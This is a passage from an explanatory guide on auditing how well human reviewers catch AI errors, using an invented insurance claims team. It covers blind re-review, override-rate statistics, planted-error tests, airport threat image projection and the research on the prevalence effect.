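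The study also does not separate lost skill from reduced attention. Doctors who had grown used to on-screen markers might have searched less carefully without them, and might have recovered after a few weeks. For an auditor, the immediate risk is the same in either case, but the remedy may differ. A short period of unaided work might restore attention, while lost skill would need retraining.

### Testing reviewers without the AI

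The EDPS checklist calls for periodic tests of how people decide without the system's support. At the insurer, such a test could use past claims, so no claimant has to wait for the result. The auditor prepares two sets of 40 claims with reference answers and removes the AI's recommendation and summary from each file. Half the claims in each set are ones the AI got wrong, because these may be harder than average.

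Ten reviewers decide set A and the other ten decide set B, and six months later they swap. Each reviewer sees new claims in the second round, but the team decides the same 80 claims in both rounds, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot be mistaken for a change in skill. Reviewers must not discuss the claims between rounds. At ten minutes a claim, each round takes a reviewer six hours and 40 minutes, less than 1% of the 720 hours available for review in six months.

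One reviewer's score is only a rough measure. Someone who decides 34 of 40 claims correctly scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the insurer should not discipline or dismiss anyone over a difference of a few points. The team's average is based on 800 decisions in each round, so a six-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

Reviewers will probably try harder in a test, so the score is likely to overstate how well they do everyday work. The insurer can reduce this effect, and give reviewers regular practice, by sending some live claims through without a recommendation. The World Economic Forum article notes that pilots fly without autopilot for a similar reason. Sixty claims a month would give each reviewer about one day of unaided work. Reviewers who joined after the AI system may need this practice most, because they may never have decided a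 claim alone.

The result also helps the insurer decide where to spend money. In the earlier invented comparison, seeing a wrong recommendation cut reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 50%. Better subject training could address the 20% of claims they get wrong unaided. The other 30 points are errors on claims they know how to decide, so the insurer should look first at the order of information on the screen and the time allowed for each claim.

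## What decision records and repeat reviews reveal

A reviewer who passes every knowledge test may still approve claims without reading them. To find out how reviewers handle ordinary cases, an auditor can study their decision records and have other people decide some of the same cases.

### What a sign-off proves

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI. Many companies rely on a manager to review a set of figures and sign off on them. In *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), an alert to auditors, PCAOB staff explained how to test such reviews and wrote that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective.

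The alert drew on the PCAOB's 2010 inspections. In 46 of 309 audits, inspectors found that the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, the auditors also had too little evidence for their opinion on the accounts. Auditors who trust a control often check the figures it protects less, so a mistake about the control can also leave them with too little evidence about those figures.

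In one example in the alert, a company has four branches, and each branch's financial controller compares its monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year, then investigates any difference above a set threshold. The auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the comparison, and checks whether the same differences appear and whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error.

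The equivalent at the invented insurer is to take a claim that a reviewer has approved, decide it again from the file and compare the two decisions. PCAOB staff also warn auditors not to infer that a control works just because no errors have come to light. They expect auditors to test any computer-generated reports that a control depends on. The insurer's auditor should therefore check the database query that produced the decision log before calculating anything from it. A query that keeps only the latest entry for each claim would omit every override that a supervisor later reversed.

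The alert explains *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), whose current version is AS 2201, but the PCAOB still lists it under *Staff Guidance* and has not moved it to *Archived Standards and Guidance*. Inspectors still found auditors who had not evaluated the specific steps a reviewer took, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The alert gives the staff's views on financial controls, so an auditor of AI review can use its reasoning but can't cite it as a rule.

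### Four indicators and their innocent explanations

Decision logs show more than sign-offs. Auditors usually calculate four indicators from them, and each can look alarming for a harmless reason.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never override | The AI is almost never wrong | The AI error rate in a random sample |
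| Time per decision | Approvals take a few seconds | The claims are simple, or the reviewer read the file earlier | Whether the reviewer opened the file; times for similar claims |
| Spread between reviewers | One reviewer overrides far less than the others | That reviewer gets easier claims, or the gap is due to chance | Reviewers who receive claims at random |
| Change over time | The override rate falls | A new model makes fewer errors | Error rates before and after each release |

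Chance alone produces a wide spread in override counts. The insurer's reviewers override 3.9% of recommendations, or about 47 of the 1,200 that each handles in a month. If all twenty were equally good and received claims at random, most of them would record between 34 and 60 overrides. A manager who praised the reviewer with 58 and warned the one with 36 might be reacting to luck. A reviewer with five overrides needs a different explanation, and so does a team in which everyone has exactly 47, because people rarely match so closely unless they are working to a quota.

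Decision times need similar care. An override often takes longer because the reviewer has to type a reason, so a slow average may reflect paperwork rather than thought. Very short times are more informative. Nobody can read a 30-page file in ten seconds, though a reviewer who decides that quickly may have read it earlier. If the log shows that they never opened the file, they decided without reading it.

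Managers can't tell from a falling override rate alone whether the AI has improved or reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose the insurer's override rate falls from 3.9% to 3.0%. That would happen if a new model halved the AI error rate to 2% while reviewers worked as before, or if the model stayed the same and the reviewers' catch rate dropped from 50% to 26%.

### The 95% figure from VioGén

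Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. When a woman reports an assault, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection she receives. In the version described in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers could raise the level but not lower it.

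Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, did the work with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Spain's interior ministry never gave Eticas the data used to build and validate the system, so the auditors relied on interviews and public records of women killed by partners. They reported that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

Eticas took that number from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, although the EDPS cites it as an audit finding. Catanzaro (2020), in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, had already traced it to a study from that year. The number therefore predates both the questionnaire that police introduced in March 2019 and the new model, with a redesigned platform called VioGén 2, that Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) describes. An auditor who quotes the number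 should date it to 2014.

Elsewhere in its report, Eticas writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score. Taken literally, this means a small minority of officers made all the changes. But if the figure refers to scores rather than officers, each officer might have raised one score in 20. An auditor would respond differently to the two patterns, and only the underlying records could show which one occurred.

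Even a current and correctly worded figure would not show whether the officers were right to agree. Because they could not lower a level, the 95% includes any who thought the risk was lower than the software did. Nobody outside the ministry knows how many of the accepted levels were too low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

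Catanzaro reports that the team responsible for VioGén measured its "area under the curve" at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the man attacked again than to one in which he did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It measures how well the tool ranks cases, not what share of the risk levels was wrong.

Later events do not show whether an officer's decision was right either. If an officer raises a risk level and police protection then prevents an attack, the decision looks unnecessary in hindsight.

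There is still reason to suspect that some officers deferred too readily. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. If the mix of cases stayed similar, that change is better evidence of this than the 95% figure.

### Two teams with the same override rate

No override rate can measure the quality of review on its own, because it depends on the AI error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*h*) and the false override rate (*f*) together:

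override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Now suppose the insurer tries out two teams, each of which reviews a month's 24,000 recommendations with an AI error rate of 4%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*h*) | 50% | 10% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 1% | 2.67% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 480 | 96 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 230 | 614 |
| **All overrides** | **710** | **710** |
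| Wrong outputs accepted | 480 | 864 |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | **710** | **1,478** |

Both teams override 3% of the recommendations. If the only possible decisions on a claim are to pay or refuse, overriding a correct recommendation always creates an error. Without review, the insurer would make 960 wrong decisions. Team A cuts that number by about a quarter and Team B increases it by more than half, but a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the teams apart.

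Review reduces errors only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means more than half of the overrides must be right. Team A's overrides are right 68% of the time, and Team B's are right 14% of the time.

An auditor who only wants to know whether review reduces the total number of errors can save work by re-examining a sample of overrides and skipping the acceptances. But if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, the auditor has to weight the errors by harm before adding them up. A team could then be worth keeping even if fewer than half of its overrides were right.

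The override rate does limit the share of AI errors that reviewers can have caught. They must override an output to catch its error, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the AI error rate. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and the AI error rate is 4%, they miss at least three quarters of the errors, even if every override is correct. The limit is 74% for both Team A and Team B, so it does not help to distinguish them.

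The same limit applies to VioGén, where officers changed 5% of the levels. If 20% of the automatic levels had been too low, officers could have corrected at most a quarter of those. If only 4% had been too low, they might have corrected all of them.

The high approval rate that Anthropic reports for its coding agent's permission prompts is similarly ambiguous, because the few requests that users don't approve could include every dangerous command or none. To interpret the rate, an auditor would need security specialists to classify a sample of requests without knowing what the users decided.

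### How blind re-review fills the gaps

Blind re-review can supply *e*, *h* and *f* together. The auditor draws a sample of past claims from the AI system's log and removes the AI's recommendation and summary, along with the first reviewer's decision and notes. The auditor must also remove anything that arrived after the decision, such as a complaint, because it could reveal that something went wrong. Senior examiners then decide the claims from scratch. The auditor compares their answers with the AI's output and the first decision to sort every claim into one of the four possible results.

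Each claim needs two examiners because even a low examiner error rate badly distorts the measured catch rate. Suppose a single examiner checks Team A's claims and gets 2% of them wrong. The examiner would mark about 461 of the month's 23,040 correct recommendations as AI errors. Reviewers rightly accepted nearly all of these but would be counted as having missed them, so Team A's true catch rate of 50% would appear to be 34%.

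Most of these mistakes disappear if two examiners decide separately and a third settles their disagreements. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which neither person knows the other's decision. In the sequential form, a second person confirms or challenges the first person's answer. That suits some daily work, but it is a poor way to set reference answers because the first judgement can influence the second.

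### Sample size

The precision of the catch rate depends on the number of wrong outputs in the sample, not on the sample's total size. The table assumes a true catch rate of 50%, an AI error rate of 4% and two examiners who each spend ten minutes on a claim.

| Claims in a random sample | Wrong outputs expected | 95% margin of error for the catch rate | Examiner hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 24 | ±20 points | 200 |
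| 1,200 | 48 | ±14 points | 400 |
| 2,400 | 96 | ±10 points | 800 |
| 9,600 | 384 | ±5 points | 3,200 |

The last row would take two examiners most of a year. Planted errors, which the next section covers, give a precise catch rate with less work, but they show how reviewers respond to errors someone has chosen, while re-review measures the errors the AI really makes.

An auditor can get a somewhat more precise estimate from the same number of claims by sampling overrides and acceptances separately. Suppose the examiners re-review 200 of Team A's 710 overrides and 1,000 of its 23,290 acceptances. They should find about 135 correct overrides, or about 480 for the whole month, and about 21 wrong acceptances, or about 490 for the month. The estimated catch rate is again about 50%, but the margin of error is 11 points instead of 14.

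Examining the 200 overrides alone would take only 67 examiner hours and would be enough to distinguish the teams. The share of correct overrides would be 68% for Team A and 14% for Team B, with a margin of error of at most seven points.

Claims should come from the whole audit period. PCAOB staff criticised auditors who had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then merely asked whether anything had changed.

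### Random and risk-weighted samples

Auditors often prefer to sample more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 20% of the insurer's claims are high-risk, such as those with handwritten documents, and the AI gets 12% of these wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. A random sample of 1,200 claims would contain about 48 wrong outputs. A sample of 600 high-risk and 600 other claims would contain about 84.

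But the auditor can't take the overall rates directly from that sample. The AI is wrong in 7% of the sampled claims but only 4% of all claims. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in high-risk claims and 35% in the others, their catch rate is 56% in the sample but 50% overall. To correct this, the auditor calculates the rates for each group separately, then weights the error rates by each group's real share of claims and the catch rates by its real share of errors.

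Weighting works only if every claim had some chance of selection. An auditor who samples only high-risk claims learns nothing about the others, and the judgement about which claims are risky may be wrong.

The PCAOB's inspections show how much the value of that judgement can vary. According to its staff update, inspectors expected to report the most serious type of deficiency in 37% of the audits chosen by risk in 2024, compared with about 19% of those chosen at random. In 2023 the figures were 40% and 39%, so choosing by risk made almost no difference. The random samples also suggest a large improvement from 2023 to 2024 that is barely visible in the risk-based ones.

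Better results over time may also mean that the examiners have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises this doubt about inspections of the four largest accounting firms. The share of their inspected audits with the most serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The drop could reflect better audits or a change in the inspections. The insurer's auditor can check for the same problem by mixing some of last year's claims into this year's re-review, without telling the examiners which they are. If the examiners find fewer errors in those claims than they did last year, they have become more lenient.

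### Agreement beyond chance

The auditor should report how often the two examiners agreed before the third one stepped in. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who approve most claims will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two examiners decide 100 claims.

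| | Examiner 2 pays | Examiner 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1 pays | 75 | 5 |
| Examiner 1 refuses | 5 | 15 |

Two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 claims. Each pays 80% of the claims, so by chance both would pay 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would refuse 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They would therefore agree on 68% by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

In a queue of simpler claims, the examiners might again agree on 90 of 100, but this time both pay all 90. Of the other ten, each examiner refuses five that the other would pay. Chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The examiners never agree on a refusal, which is the decision most likely to end in a complaint.

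Kappa can be low simply because one answer is rare, so the auditor should print the table of decisions next to it. A high kappa can also mislead, because two examiners who learned the policy terms from the same manager may share a misreading and agree on the wrong answer. Including one examiner from outside the department makes this less likely.

### Cases with no agreed answer

Sometimes the third examiner cannot settle a claim either, because the policy wording supports both answers. It is better to leave such claims unresolved and calculate how much they could change the result. Pressing the examiners to agree would produce a neat figure that isn't credible.

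Suppose a re-review finds 48 recommendations that were clearly wrong, of which reviewers caught 24. Another 12 claims have no agreed answer. Reviewers accepted the AI's recommendation in nine of these and overrode it in three. Leaving out the disputed claims gives a catch rate of 50%. If the AI was wrong only in the nine that reviewers accepted, the rate is 24 of 57, or 42%. If it was wrong only in the three they overrode, the rate is 27 of 51, or 53%. The audit report can give the 50% rate, the range of 42% to 53% from the disputed claims, and the margin of error from sampling.

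Disputed claims also show what the insurer should fix. If eight of the 12 concern the same clause about gradual leaks, the insurer needs to clarify that clause before more reviewer training would help.

In rating work at AI companies, most cases may be disputed. An auditor can then use how often experts agree with each other as the standard for raters. If two specialists prefer the same chatbot answer in 75% of comparisons, a rater who agrees with each of them about 75% of the time meets that standard. This comparison measures only agreement, so it cannot show that the specialists are right.

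### The EDPS's objections to sampling

The EDPS accepts that staff cannot always check every automated decision in fields such as welfare, but it has reservations about relying on samples. Reviewers examine sampled decisions after they have taken effect, when people may already have been harmed. People whose cases are not sampled may never learn of an error or have it put right, and the sample may miss a fault that mainly affects a small group.

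These objections are strongest where sampling replaces review of each case. At the insurer, a reviewer has already seen each claim, and the sample only measures how well that review worked. Even so, a random sample of 1,200 claims would uncover only about 24 of the 480 errors that reviewers missed that month. The insurer could correct those 24, but about 456 would remain. To find them, it has to look for features that the 24 share, such as a document type or model version, and search for other claims with those features.

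The sample can also hide failures that affect small groups. If 2% of claimants file in a minority language, the sample will contain about 24 of their claims and perhaps one wrong recommendation. Reviewers could miss every error in that language without affecting the overall result. The EDPS recommends choosing samples that can reveal differences between groups, which here means drawing several hundred extra claims in that language and reporting them separately.

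It also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system reports low confidence, using the findings to improve the system and training, and being open about the method. An auditor should not choose the whole sample based on the system's reported confidence, because an AI system can be wrong even when it reports high confidence. The insurer can publish how it selects claims, but it should not tell reviewers in advance which ones the examiners will see.

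## Testing reviewers with planted errors

At the hypothetical insurer, two examiners need 400 hours of blind re-review to find about 48 wrong recommendations. Planting a similar number of errors in the queue takes far less work, because the auditor already knows which outputs are wrong and only has to check which ones reviewers override.

### How to run the test

Suppose the auditor plants 60 wrong recommendations over one month, taking the error types from the incident file, the blind re-review and the vendor's list of the model's known failures. If the auditor plants them in the proportions that the re-review found, the overall catch rate can serve as an estimate for the real queue. If the auditor adds extra copies of a rare but serious error, the results need to be weighted afterwards, like the claims in a risk-weighted sample.

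The most realistic planted errors are ones the AI has actually made. The auditor copies a closed claim that the AI got wrong, changes the names and dates, keeps the AI's recommendation and sends the copy to a reviewer who has not seen the claim. If there are too few such claims, the auditor can change a fact in a closed file so that a correct recommendation becomes wrong, for example by replacing a report of slow seepage with one of a burst pipe.

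Two senior examiners then decide each planted claim without seeing the recommendation, using only what reviewers can open on their screens. If the examiners cannot find the error, the screen's design is at fault, and the auditor should report this separately from the reviewers' catch rate.

The auditor also prepares 60 copied claims with correct recommendations. Without these, a reviewer who recognized the copies by some oddity, such as an unusual date format, could override every copy and score 100%.

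The software mixes these 120 claims into the month's 24,000 at random times, including at the end of shifts. Each reviewer receives six of them, three with wrong recommendations and three with correct ones. Staff know that the insurer runs such tests but not when, and supervisors do not know which claims are planted. The software blocks every payment and letter that a planted claim would trigger.

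The auditor writes the scoring rules before the test starts. An override counts as a catch only if the reviewer's reason matches the planted error. If a reviewer rejects a claim for a missing signature without noticing the error about the burst pipe, the auditor records a lucky override. The auditor counts escalations separately. The table shows invented results.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
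|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe classified as a gradual leak | 18 | 5 |
| Payment recommended on a lapsed policy | 14 | 7 |
| Amount misread from a scanned invoice | 10 | 8 |
| AI summary cites a document that is not in the file | 10 | 6 |
| Recommendation based on another customer's document | 8 | 4 |
| **All** | **60** | **30** |

Reviewers did best on scanned invoices, which the old model often misread, and worst on burst pipes, which the new model gets wrong. That pattern fits reviewers whose training is out of date. Each type had only a few cases, so the auditor should confirm the pattern with more before the insurer redesigns its course.

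The auditor debriefs reviewers after the month ends. Each reviewer sees the planted errors they received, with the evidence that should have revealed them, and explains what they looked at. The auditor compares these explanations with the log. If reviewers never opened the file in 22 of the 30 misses, more training on policy terms is unlikely to help much.

### Threat image projection at airports

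Airports use a similar test called threat image projection (TIP). In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to earlier work on radar monitoring and industrial inspection, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

In cabin baggage screening, the software adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. For checked baggage, the software can instead show prepared images of whole bags, because the screener does not see the passenger or the luggage.

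In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) tested whether catch rates distinguish good screeners from weak ones by comparing each screener's rate on even and odd days. Among 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data, so a screener's rate on even days poorly predicted their rate on odd days. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months.

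Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations for the difference. The cabin threats were so easy that almost everyone scored near the top. Their difficulty also varied with the bag and position the software placed them in, whereas each checked-baggage threat always appeared in the same prepared image. An auditor of claims review should therefore avoid planting errors that nearly everyone catches, and give different reviewers the same planted claims where possible.

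A much larger study is more favourable to the method. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups, but decisions with consequences for one person call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

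| Reliability | Threats per screener, first half-year | Threats per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The requirement roughly doubled because screeners' scores rose and bunched together near the top. The data cannot show whether screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

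They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these tests, with the odds of catching the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in the score. But screeners caught a smaller share of real items than of projected ones, so someone who scores 90% on TIP will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. The scores are more useful for ranking screeners or tracking change than for estimating the true catch rate.

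One likely reason is that some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. TIP can also get screeners into the habit of wrongly assuming that a bag is safe when the system reports that a suspicious item was not a projection. Claims reviewers could make the same mistake if they come to treat every strange claim as a test.

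### Gold-standard questions in data labelling

Companies that hire people to label data often mix in "gold-standard questions", items whose correct labels they already know. A worker who gets too many wrong may receive more training or lose access to the task. An AI company can check its raters the same way by including pairs of chatbot answers where one answer contains a factual error that experts have confirmed.

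These questions usually test whether someone can label an item without help. But claims reviewers see a recommendation first, so a planted error tests whether they can reject a wrong one. If a labelling tool fills in a label and asks the worker to confirm it, the company needs gold-standard items with wrong labels filled in, because otherwise a worker who confirms everything gets a perfect score.

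Reusing the same gold-standard questions lets workers recognise them or share the answers. Matters of taste also make poor gold-standard questions, because a worker may have a good reason to disagree with the official answer. If many otherwise reliable workers miss the same question, the auditor should check the official answer before blaming them.

### How certain the catch rate is

Reviewers caught 30 of the 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 50%. A different set of 60 would probably have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, estimates the range:

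(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 38% to 62%. The simplest textbook formula gives a similar interval, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If reviewers caught ten out of ten errors, it would give a catch rate of exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

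The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for planted errors being easier to catch than real ones. It also assumes 60 independent tests, so planting 60 near-copies of one claim would reveal little about other errors.

To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 95% of errors, an auditor must plant at least 59 errors, and the reviewers must catch all of them. A team with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, which is just below the 5% limit. With 58 errors, the probability would be 5.1%. Allowing one miss raises the number of planted errors needed to 93.

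Good teams can easily fail such a test. A team that catches 97% of errors has only about a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row. The auditor must fix the number of planted errors beforehand, because one who keeps planting errors until the team catches 59 in a row will eventually get that result even from a weaker team.

Scores for individual reviewers are much less certain because each reviewer saw only three errors. If all twenty had a true catch rate of 50%, two or three would still catch none by chance, and another two or three would catch all three. For a reviewer who caught two of three, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 94%.

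The next table shows how long it takes to collect better evidence if each reviewer receives five planted errors a month, or 100 for the team. The intervals assume that reviewers catch half of the planted errors.

| Planted errors | 95% interval | Time for the team | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | About 4 working days | 4 months |
| 60 | 38% to 62% | 12 working days | 1 year |
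| 100 | 40% to 60% | 1 month | 1 year 8 months |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 4 months | 6 years 8 months |

The airport data support a similar conclusion. Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicts how reliability grows with the number of tests. If 100 planted errors give a reliability of 0.7, the formula gives about 0.10 for a month's five errors and 0.58 for a year's 60. These figures would apply to the insurer only if its reviewers differed from one another as much as the screeners did, but they are a strong reason not to rank reviewers monthly.

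### Sensitivity and willingness to override

The catch rate alone does not measure how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, because someone who overrides every recommendation catches every error. Hofer and Schwaninger found this problem among airport cabin baggage screeners. Some never raised an alarm on bags without a projected threat, while one did so for 19% of them.

Signal detection theory separates two influences on the result. Langer and colleagues call them sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors. Response bias is how readily they report an error once they see some evidence of one. The usual measures are:

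- Sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)
- Criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]/2

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(1%) is about −2.33. A *d*′ of 0 means reviewers override wrong and correct outputs equally often. A higher *c* means they demand stronger evidence before overriding. The formulas assume that the evidence varies by the same amount for correct and wrong outputs, which may be only roughly true.

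They also explain the difference between the two invented teams that override 3% of recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*h*) | 50% | 10% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 1% | 2.67% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.33 | 0.65 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 1.16 | 1.61 |

Team B's main problem is low sensitivity. If its manager made the reviewers suspicious enough to catch half of the errors, they would also override about 26% of correct recommendations, or some 5,900 a month. Team B needs to get better at recognising errors. Gaube and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including poorly designed screens, too little time to look, and gaps in training, attention or motivation. The auditor can use the debrief to find out which apply.

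Team A can distinguish errors fairly well but is cautious about acting on them. A manager can reduce that caution through instructions and targets, for example by no longer requiring a long written justification for each override. If Team A overrode more readily and its false override rate rose to 2%, its catch rate would rise to 61% at the same sensitivity. It would miss 377 errors a month instead of 480 but wrongly override 461 correct recommendations instead of 230. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong override.

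To calculate *d*′, the auditor needs a good estimate of *f*. The 60 planted correct recommendations are too few, because a team with a false override rate of 2% would override only about one of them. Re-reviewing a sample of the month's real overrides gives a better estimate. Rates of 0% and 100% also need adjusting, because *z* is infinite for both. One common rule replaces a perfect score on *n* errors with 1 − 1/(2*n*), which turns three catches out of three into 83%. For a single reviewer, *d*′ would depend more on that rule than on the reviewer's ability.

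### Why people miss rare errors

The main threat to a planted-error test is the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planting many errors makes errors more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they do in ordinary work.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

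In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and different images. Ten worked as in the original study, and the other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

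Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had pressed the "no target" key too quickly. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. The insurer could still easily test a correction button, because it has several hours between a morning decision and the evening batch of letters.

Experienced professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammogram readers judge the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cautions that the researchers chose these cases specially, so 30% is not the clinic's overall miss rate. The article suggests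 that rarity may account for about half of the cancers readers miss.

How often each type of error occurs also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's AI is wrong in 4% of claims, but an error type that makes up one in forty of its mistakes appears in only 0.1% of claims, so each reviewer would see about one a month.

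*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of these experiments, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the evidence people demanded, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average shift may be too high.

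Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the effect among 106 people who received such feedback, but no reliable increase in misses among 98 who did not. Claims reviewers seldom learn whether a decision was right, so the effect at the insurer could be weaker than in many laboratory studies. The mammography result suggests it may still occur, because readers in a clinic do not get an immediate answer either.

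Participants in all of these experiments looked at images, often for only a few seconds, whereas a claims reviewer reads documents for several minutes. The auditor therefore cannot take a correction factor from this research and has to check for the effect in the review queue.

### Keeping frequent planting from flattering the result

Planting errors to measure a review can also improve it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 extra trials with a known target, either spread among the others or grouped in a block with some empty displays. In later experiments with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the planted trials showed most often.

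The benefit appeared even without feedback, but feedback after planted trials improved accuracy further. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback for organisations that want people to find more targets. An auditor who wants to measure ordinary performance should withhold feedback until the test ends. The insurer can run both kinds of exercise, but it should not report a training score as the everyday catch rate.

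The simplest precaution is to spread the planted errors out. Over a month, 60 errors and 60 correct copies raise the share of wrong recommendations at the insurer only from 4% to 4.2%. If the auditor put them all into one day, the share would rise to about 8%. The errors have to be spread over a longer period when the AI rarely fails. With an error rate of 0.1%, planting the same 60 errors over a month would more than triple the share of wrong outputs, so the auditor would need a year or more.

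If the auditor can't avoid a dense test, signal detection formulas can roughly correct the catch rate. Suppose reviewers in such a test catch 70% of planted errors and override 3% of correct recommendations, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2.4. If they override only 1% of correct recommendations in ordinary work, and their sensitivity is the same there, their ordinary catch rate is about 53%. The average result from Caruso and colleagues supports the assumption of equal sensitivity, but sensitivity varied between studies, and Becker and colleagues suspect that planted targets can improve it. The auditor should therefore report 53% as an estimate alongside the measured 70%.

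A better check compares the same checker's miss rates on the AI's own errors and on independently planted ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the first rate by the second. At the insurer, blind re-review and the planted test both give a miss rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1. If reviewers missed 50% of real errors but only 25% of planted ones, the ratio would be 2, and the planted test would overstate how many real errors they catch. This could happen because the planted errors are too easy or too frequent, or because the AI's own mistakes are especially persuasive.

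Organizations can also use planted errors to keep reviewers attentive over the long term, but the evidence that this helps in professional work is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. An insurer that wants to catch more errors might do better to pay for a second reviewer on high-stakes claims.

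### Fairness to reviewers

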